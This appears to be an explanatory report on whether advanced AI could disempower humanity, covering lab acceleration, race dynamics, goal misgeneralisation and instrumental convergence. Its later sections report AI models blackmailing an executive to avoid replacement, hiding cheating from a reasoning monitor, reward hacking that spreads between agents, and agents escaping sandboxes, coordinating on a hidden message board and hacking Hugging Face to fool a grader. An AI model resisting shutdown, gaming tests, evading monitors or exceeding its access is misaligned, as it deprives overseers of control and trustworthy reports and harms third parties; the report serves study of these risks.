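OpenAI has reported a similar gap. Its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. Weak judgement would be a particular problem for recursive self-improvement, because a system that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones will build on some of the bad ones. But a research company can still gain a great deal from an assistant that needs correcting.

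### How fast the companies themselves are moving

Tests given to public models can miss acceleration inside a company, where staff use newer models and far more computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used private data and staff interviews. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

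*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that even METR's team had not expected such a large speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published version to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

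Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. According to Huxiu, AI accounted for 91.3% of the code changes at DeepMind, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instructions.

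Those figures are consistent with each other if writing code was never the main limit on research. The same is true of Anthropic's report that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025 and METR's estimate of about a twofold increase in progress.

Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not be a reversal, because he meant AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim that the loop runs on its own. The lab released four models in five weeks, but they differed partly in how they traded speed against depth, so they did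 not represent four generations of progress. His interview remark is also weaker evidence than an index, at least until DeepMind publishes a new index that has bent upwards.

Since METR's assessment, Davidson, who has built mathematical models of intelligence explosions, expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A doubling of speed without a matching acceleration in computing power contradicts the view that a shortage of chips would cancel out any gain from extra research work. The shortage could still matter later, when AI does most of the thinking and has to wait for experiments, and Davidson writes that it "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if there is no further acceleration, and doubts that people could handle even this.

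Dung's first premise does not require an explosion. He allows until 2100 for AI capable of disempowering humanity, and a loop with *h* slightly above *s* would still leave more than seventy years of progress, funded by most of the world's largest technology companies. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic about an explosion but thinks that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way. An explosion would, however, change how much warning people get. A permanent technical plateau now looks unlikely, but a long pause below the level Dung's premise requires is still quite possible, since a machine may be brilliant at software and mathematics without being able to overpower everybody.

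### Why each company races

Suppose two companies could each build such a system, and both know that going too fast is dangerous. Each can hold back or race. If both hold back, they share the market and have time to make their systems safe, which is worth 8 to each of them. If one races alone, it gets a commanding lead worth 10, and the other is left with 1. If both race, they still share the market, but the greater risk of disaster reduces its value to 4 for each. The table lists Company A's payoff first in each pair.

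| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **Company A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (10 against 8) or races (4 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, when each could have had 8 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger. Persuading just one of them to be more careful only makes it lose the market to the other.

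But the dilemma depends on the numbers. If both companies believe that an all-out race would probably destroy them, the 4s become 0s, and A would rather be left behind with 1 than race against a rival who is racing. Each might still race in the hope that the other gives way, and if both do, disaster follows. If instead even a lone racer runs a serious risk, the 10s become 7s while the 4s stay at 4, and neither company wants to race against a rival who holds back. Both can then safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same, but if either expects a race, both will race.

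Katja Grace argues in *AI is not an arms race* (2023) that the usual picture of a race is misleading because the winner might be the AI. If that is right, winning is worth far less than companies think. But a company can accept the danger and still race if it believes it is more careful than its rivals. Being left behind might then seem even worse, because it would mean leaving the most dangerous technology in the world to someone careless. Concern about safety can therefore make a race worse as well as better.

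Penalties can also change the result, if the government catches racing often enough. Suppose it fines a company 5 for racing. If it catches half of those who race, the expected fine is 2.5. Racing while the other company holds back is then worth 7.5, less than the 8 for holding back too. But racing when the other company races is worth 1.5, still more than the 1 for holding back, so each company will hold back only if it trusts the other to. If the government catches 70%, the expected fine rises to 3.5, and holding back is the better choice whatever the other company does.

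Two companies can sometimes manage without a government if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Treat the numbers in the table as monthly payoffs, and let *d* be the chance each month that the contest is still undecided a month later. Both companies promise to hold back for as long as the other does. A cheat gets 10 a month until its rival finds out after *m* months, and 4 a month from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating as long as

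*d*^*m* ≥ (10 − 8) / (10 − 4) = 1/3.

If *d* is 90%, a company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least 11 months. If *d* is 70%, four months are enough. Recursive self-improvement would lower *d* because a short lead could become decisive, so the agreement would hold only if companies caught cheating much sooner. The agreement is also harder to maintain with more companies, because each has to monitor all the others and a single company that refuses to join can undermine it for everyone.

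### Attempts to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

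The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The heads of an industry rarely ask for a way to restrain it. But the statement does not call for a pause, and nobody had to give anything up to sign it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would also like companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government, which would have been a better test of how much they were prepared to do.

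*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and said it would move resources towards safety. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the company's training.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought the companies might find it difficult to agree. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so safety may not have been its only reason to want a slower pace.

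On 20 September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in response. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause also covered evaluation of those models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

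These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition, but they were too short to put it far behind. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working for those 11 days would have lengthened its horizons by about 7%. If a company stopped for a whole year, its rivals' horizons would grow to about ten times their earlier length. OpenAI paused only long enough to repair something that had gone visibly wrong, then went back to work. Such pauses are well worth making, but deciding not to build a kind of system at all is a much bigger step.

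Longer restraint probably needs rules that bind everyone. In November, Amodei proposed one such rule, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to develop the next one. The main political objection in the United States is that China would not pause, so an American pause would only give away the lead. This is the same reasoning as in the table above, applied to countries instead of companies. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so.

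Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke the competition it is meant to win. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in taking over the world. If so, American officials may be assuming the worst outcome in the table when a better one is available. But it would be rash to rely on this alone, because a country can change its mind quickly if it sees a rival about to win, and China's present intentions are a poor guide to what it would do in secret during a pause.

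Joy's example of successful restraint was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the history of those weapons gives some reason for caution. The 1972 treaty banning them had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for almost two decades after joining it.

AI may be even harder to inspect. Rendall and colleagues observe that it is harder to count than planes or missiles. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. One researcher at a frontier company said that checking whether everyone obeyed a limit would be "a nightmare". Data centres would be easier to inspect because they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity. How much this helps depends on whether progress needs more and more chips, which is also the question that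 divides people over the intelligence explosion. If it does, governments can slow progress by monitoring chips, and an explosion is less likely anyway. If AI can keep improving itself on the chips that companies already have, an explosion is more likely, and inspectors who count chips will miss it.

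## Why a powerful AI might have goals that conflict with human survival

Dung's third and fourth premises are that some highly capable AI will have goals its makers did not intend, and that some of those goals will lead it to act against humanity. People may therefore build a machine that would kill everybody, even though hardly anyone wants to. An AI has a goal in this sense, with or without feelings, if it picks actions because they lead to a certain result, as a chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate.

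### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be enormously skilled in this sense and use all of that skill to calculate more digits of pi. The thesis is the usual answer to a common objection that a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would be too intelligent to do it for a silly reason.

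Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way but is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes a similar point with paperclips. If a rich alien paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them. The planning would be the same for a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

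Some philosophers think there are moral facts that any good enough reasoner would discover. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a mind able to work out the truths of mathematics could work out moral truths too. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is not enough to show that a powerful AI could be one, because people can also imagine a brilliant creationist, and they should still expect a powerful AI to realise that evolution happened. This is a reasonable point about knowledge, but it refutes the orthogonality thesis only if knowing that something is wrong stops every mind from doing it, and plenty of people do things they know are wrong. Bostrom adds that a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

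The orthogonality thesis proves much less than people sometimes assume. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns only what is logically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that "very few combinations are impossible" is easy to misread as "every combination is about equally likely". Bostrom also made the bolder claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values. In 2012 it was natural to imagine programmers writing the goal as a formula, and counting sand is easier to express that way than human values are. It is far from clear that the claim holds for models that begin by learning from vast amounts of human writing. An argument that bad goals are likely therefore has to consider how training works.

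### How training can produce the wrong goal

Training scores only a model's behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour, they get the same score, and nothing in the process favours the one the developers intended.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each level lasts ten moves. Picking up a key takes one move, opening a chest takes another and uses up the key, and only opened chests score points. The training levels have three keys and ten chests.

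One possible agent aims to open chests. Another aims above all to collect keys, and opens chests only when no keys are left. In a level with three keys, both agents collect all three, open three chests and score 3. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the first agent scores 3 again. The second uses all ten of its moves to collect keys and scores 0, although it navigates as well as before.

The real agent did much the same. In levels full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A better scoring rule would not have helped, since the rule was right from the start. In other cases, the score itself is faulty. For example, researchers rewarded one agent for having no dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

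The problem in the chest game is easy to fix by training on some levels with plenty of keys. Developers do something like this when they train models on a wide variety of tasks. But they can only include situations they have thought of and can safely set up. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, gives an example of one they can't include. A very powerful AI that wants praise might replace people with puppets that praise it all day. Ordinary training would not have corrected this, because a weak model never has the option of replacing people.

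### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky has long used human beings as his main example of the same problem. Natural selection favoured whichever of our ancestors left the most copies of their genes. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, he imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who might have made creatures that cared only about this. They would eat only because they had reasoned that reproduction required food, and would see no point in sex with birth control. Humans instead acquired a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which led to surviving children well enough in the conditions of the time. People later invented contraceptives, which let them satisfy the desire for sex without having children, and most people who learn what natural selection favours feel no obligation to pursue it.

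The comparison is weaker than it first looks. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that most people still want children, and generally their own, even though they could choose a genetically superior father from a sperm bank. So even with contraception available, people still want something close to what evolution selected for. But hardly any men see donating to a sperm bank as the greatest opportunity of their lives, as they would if they really cared about making copies of their genes.

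Barnett and colleagues object that evolution and AI training work on different things. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life, so its influence on anyone's particular motives is crude. Gradient descent, the standard training method, directly adjusts all the numbers in the model, and they think it is more like the way a human brain learns than like evolution. Someone raised in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral, for example, will very probably think so too. S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, replies that many cultures have condemned extramarital sex without managing to prevent it. Both examples seem right, because upbringing is good at teaching people what their society approves of but less effective at making them act on it when they badly want something else.

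Carlsmith adds that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because no human had the concept until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn what people mean by honesty and harm early in training, before developers try to make them honest and harmless. A concept is easier to turn into a motive if the model already has it, but the model might still understand the concept perfectly and not care about it.

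These differences greatly weaken the strongest version of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and one case of a very different process cannot support that claim. But the differences do not remove the problem. Researchers trained the key-collecting agent by gradient descent, with direct control over all its numbers, and it still acquired the wrong goal.

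### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

An odd goal, such as one involving keys, does not by itself make a machine dangerous. The argument that such a machine would be a threat also depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any final goal leads to the same few intermediate goals.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect themselves from harm and their goals from alteration, and would acquire resources and use them efficiently. His favourite example is a robot that only wants to play good chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on his own website, explains that such a robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It might also copy itself so that losing one copy would matter less.

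Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do so.

Bostrom's list has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Keeping one's goals is on the list because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. This would give a misaligned AI a reason to resist correction, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

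A modest goal may not be enough to prevent any of this. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It could still use more resources to check the count, check it again, and then build a better instrument for checking. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do. An AI that had to compete for resources, or for which extra effort had a downside, would often do better to stop checking.

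Bostrom concludes that such an AI might behave well only as long as doing so was useful to it. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would cooperate with people while that produced more digits, and destroy them if that would produce more. It might treat people as a threat because they could switch it off, and it could certainly use the matter and energy they depend on.

### From "useful" to "will take over"

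Thorstad's 2026 paper is mainly about how many claims this reasoning runs together. He distinguishes three:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

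Claim 1 is hard to deny. Bostrom starts his definition with it and infers claim 2. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung goes almost straight from claim 1 to claim 3, writing that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity "because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals".

Thorstad's reply is close to Svarc's point about the father. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank, however useful the money, even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This illustrates the gap between claims 1 and 2. He likes to be paid every month, so he does pursue money to some degree, but it doesn't follow that he would pursue it to the point of enslaving everybody, as claim 3 would require.

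Some misaligned AIs would be harmless, such as one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that wants something else so much that this outweighs everything. Thorstad thinks the usual examples fall far short of showing this, partly because they involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the instruction much better than the machines in the old thought experiments, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a fraudster can also explain clearly why fraud is wrong.

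Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, show roughly that keeping one's options open is the best choice for most possible sets of values. Suppose a robot can either let people shut it down or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and shutdown ranks first in 6 of them. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the robot would rather stay on.

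Thorstad's neatest objection replaces the shutdown state with six harmless states, in each of which the robot counts sheep forever in a slightly different way. Six of the nine outcomes are now harmless, so by the same reasoning the chance that the robot would choose to count sheep is 6/9, or about 67%. Either the problem of dangerous AI can be solved this easily, or the robot will notice that all the sheep-counting is much the same. If it notices, its choice depends on what it values rather than on the number of outcomes.

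He also objects that training does not pick values at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but this tells us little about what the next passer-by will do. In the theorems, "power" only means being well placed to get what one wants, and a machine that wanted to protect whales could be just as powerful in this sense. Thorstad concludes that we cannot infer a dangerous desire for power merely from the fact that an agent has goals.

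Thorstad is right about the theorems. His bank example is less conclusive, because an AI may not have his scruples. Claim 3 is also stronger than his opponents need. It is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power on a large scale. If one system in a thousand did so, claim 3 would be false, but people might still be in serious trouble. How serious would depend largely on the other 999, which might help to stop it unless they were copies of the same model and had the same fault.

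### What an AI would gain from power over people

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that humans would not automatically lose power if an AI sought and gained it. "Power" can mean power *to* do things or power *over* someone. A scientist who cures cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do her patients. Only power over others has to come at someone's expense, but instrumental convergence concerns power to do things.

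An AI might want power over people to use their work or to stop them interfering. Bales points out that both reasons apply only if the AI is neither too weak nor too strong, since one that is too weak can't control anyone and one that is strong enough has little use for human workers and little to fear from them. Even between those extremes, force may not be the best method. Countries often do better by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them, and an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

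A very powerful AI could still harm people without seeking to rule them, by taking the resources they need to live. Bales thinks the scope of the AI's goals is crucial to this risk. An AI that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no reason to take the world's farmland, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might find a use for anything. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky has described, it would have a use for the atoms in human bodies. In a milder possible outcome, people would keep the Earth and live well on it while AIs ran the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

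Bales finds the argument that AIs would radically disempower humanity fairly strong if they are vastly more capable than people, have goals of unlimited scope and pursue them without restraint. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Companies have a reason to give AIs broader goals, since an assistant that can run a business for ten years is worth more than one that can advise on a single trade. But a ten-year goal is still limited, and Carlsmith observes that there is no obvious commercial demand for an AI that cares about all future galaxies.

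### Strange motives that are safe enough

Much of the optimism about alignment comes from seeing current models follow instructions in situations they weren't trained for. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming. This may extend to much more powerful systems, which developers could build gradually. They could train an AI that they trust with research tasks that take a person a year, then have it build and check a successor that they can trust with two-year tasks. If each system did the same for the next, none would have to align one far more capable than itself.

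Critics replied under the post that this assumes the hardest part, a first AI that deserves trust. One commenter noted that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. That kind of cheating is fairly easy to catch because a computer can check the code. It is harder to check whether a plan for making the next AI safer would work, and a mistake there would affect every later system in the chain.

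Carlsmith, who wrote his essay on AI motives shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, thinks an AI doesn't need perfect motives to be safe. He imagines one AI guided by honesty and another guided by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that happens to produce honest behaviour throughout training. The second AI will do something odd sooner or later, but this is a catastrophe only if the two concepts differ in a situation where the AI could gain dangerous power by lying. Honest people also disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases, and they can usually be trusted anyway.

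He makes the same point with pictures of cats. Image models don't recognise cats quite as people do, and altered pictures that would fool no human can fool them, but they still get most new photographs right. Producing the most catlike image possible would take a more accurate concept of a cat, because searching for an extreme tends to find whatever is wrong with the concept. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares worry too much about tasks that involve this kind of search. Small errors in an AI's values could ruin everything if it reshapes the whole future according to them, but an AI that only has to recognise and reject options such as lying to its developers or resisting shutdown can manage with a rougher idea of what is wrong with them.

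This is the best of the optimistic replies, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it could fail. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money for years, and every prohibition will get in the way. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without lying. If it gives the prohibition too little weight, it will lie when the gain is large enough, and if it gives the prohibition too much, it will be too timid to be useful. More prohibitions would help only against routes to power that somebody has foreseen. Carlsmith says that relying on AIs smarter than humans to reject power, when their motives are alien, "seems extremely dangerous", but unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he doesn't think it would almost certainly fail.

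### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett and colleagues argue that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Every day millions of people use AI in situations that training never covered, and hardly any of them find it planning to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of the models' motives, because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but it isn't sensible to believe it without specific evidence.

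The comparison is a little unfair, because training adjusts an AI millions of times until it behaves as wanted, and nobody did this to the colleague to get cookies. People also have long experience of colleagues. S.K. also points out that no current AI could survive without people or take over, so even one with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying.

Good behaviour by today's models is less reassuring if the theory that powerful AI will be deadly also predicts it. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI is equally likely to be safe or deadly, and that today's models had a 95% chance of behaving well if the safe theory is true. If they had a 90% chance of behaving well under the deadly theory, seeing them do so raises the chance of safety only from 50% to 51%. If they had a 50% chance under the deadly theory, the chance of safety rises to about 66%.

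Yudkowsky and Soares may choose either figure, but they have to use it consistently. They cite models that blackmailed people or cheated in tests as just what their theory predicts. If the theory does predict such behaviour, then good behaviour has to count as evidence against it. Carlsmith, who is worried about alignment himself, makes this complaint about people who share that worry in general.

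Barnett and colleagues say that the cases of AI misconduct reveal "human drives" rather than alien ones, since Hitler, whom the chatbot Grok briefly imitated, was human. This theory is also hard to refute, because almost any misconduct by a model trained on human writing can look human. S.K. gives as a counterexample the odd fascination with spirals that several models have shown. He adds that human drives would be little comfort, given what humans have done with power.

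A theory can be true even if nobody can test it yet, so calling the argument for AI danger unfalsifiable does little to show that AI is safe. It is a much stronger objection to near certainty about the danger, because people normally become that sure of a theory by seeing it pass tests it could have failed.

### What each side would have to show

To justify their confidence, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the faults training leaves in an AI's motives nearly always matter in situations where it could take over, not just that the motives are strange or fail somewhere. They would also have to explain why developers won't find and correct the faults in weaker systems first. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are too powerful to control easily but too weak to conquer the world, and they note that language models have become much more obedient with each round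 of corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their view easier to test by predicting what will go wrong during that period, and how often.

Someone who thinks the risk is 10% only has to show it is reasonably likely that at least one powerful system will have an ambitious goal and too weak a reason to hold back, and that neither people nor other AIs will stop it in time.

Optimists would need to show that models keep to their instructions when breaking them would clearly help with the task, when detection seems unlikely and when the situation is unlike anything in training. A pleasant conversation is very weak evidence of this, and so is a refusal that requires the AI to give up nothing. Carlsmith suggests training models to reject one range of dangerous options and then testing them on a different range, which researchers can do now. Optimists would also need a way to tell a model that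 rejects such options from one that has recognised the test. Even then, until an AI has its first real opportunity to take over, every test would have to use an opportunity that was fake or too small to matter.

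## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

No existing AI could overpower humanity, so researchers cannot observe what one with that ability would do. They can check whether, and how often, current models already do the smaller things one would expect from the argument. They can also study a real case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to.

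### What would count as evidence

If training can give a model goals its developers never intended, some models should competently pursue the wrong goal. Faulty code may be a mistake, but a model that writes useless code designed to pass the test is pursuing the score instead of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that gains access, resources or freedom from correction beyond what its task requires would be evidence of power-seeking. Researchers also look for models that behave better when they appear to be under test, because such a model could pass every safety test and still be dangerous.

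It matters whether a study shows that a model can do something, that it tends to do it, or that it does it in ordinary use. A model can blackmail someone if it writes a convincing threat when told to. It tends to blackmail if it often does so unprompted in some particular situation. It blackmails in ordinary use if customers encounter this behaviour with the usual instructions and safeguards in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates capability from propensity, which it defines as how often and why a system uses a capability.

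Serious misbehaviour is hardest to study in ordinary use, because it is rare there. But if agents carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would still be a thousand such failures a day.

### Tests built to tempt a model

The best-known staged conflict comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In one scenario, they instructed the model to promote American industry. The model then learned from the emails that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage,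 blackmail became less common but did not stop.

This shows a tendency in one very unusual situation. Lynch and colleagues had arranged the emails so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models are also old by now. A more worrying result came when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. These conclusions were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference. Still, the difference is the opposite of what one would expect if the model had only been playing along with an obvious fiction.

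Training a model not to misbehave can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor reading this reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, so that a model scored lower if its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Models trained hard on this score kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in their written reasoning.

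### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

All these tests examined one model at a time, whereas companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code was faulty, so correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

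Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Some of this behaviour is less sinister than it sounds. In the first round of one team experiment, before there was anything to copy, a third of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence in their instructions cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents working in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. The agents may have treated the sentence as permission, despite the rule. Agents who saw a teammate's cheat were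 also partly learning a method, because it showed them working code for a problem that honest code could not pass.

The cheating did not always last either. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

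Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most experiments, and he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The most important finding for safety is that testing a model alone can badly underestimate how much it will misbehave around others.

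### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal system and found ways to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the system on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

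By 8 July the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided up the work, gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

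Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, probably because of an unrelated process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. SC Media reports that Hugging Face's AI system had detected the breach. Other agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the message board reappeared.

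There were other cases that summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its closed environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that Anthropic agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

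### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and many of them were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours the agents had worked out the answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and expected the grader to check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the grader.

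The grader made no such check, so the agents could have skipped the attack, submitted their answers immediately and received full marks.

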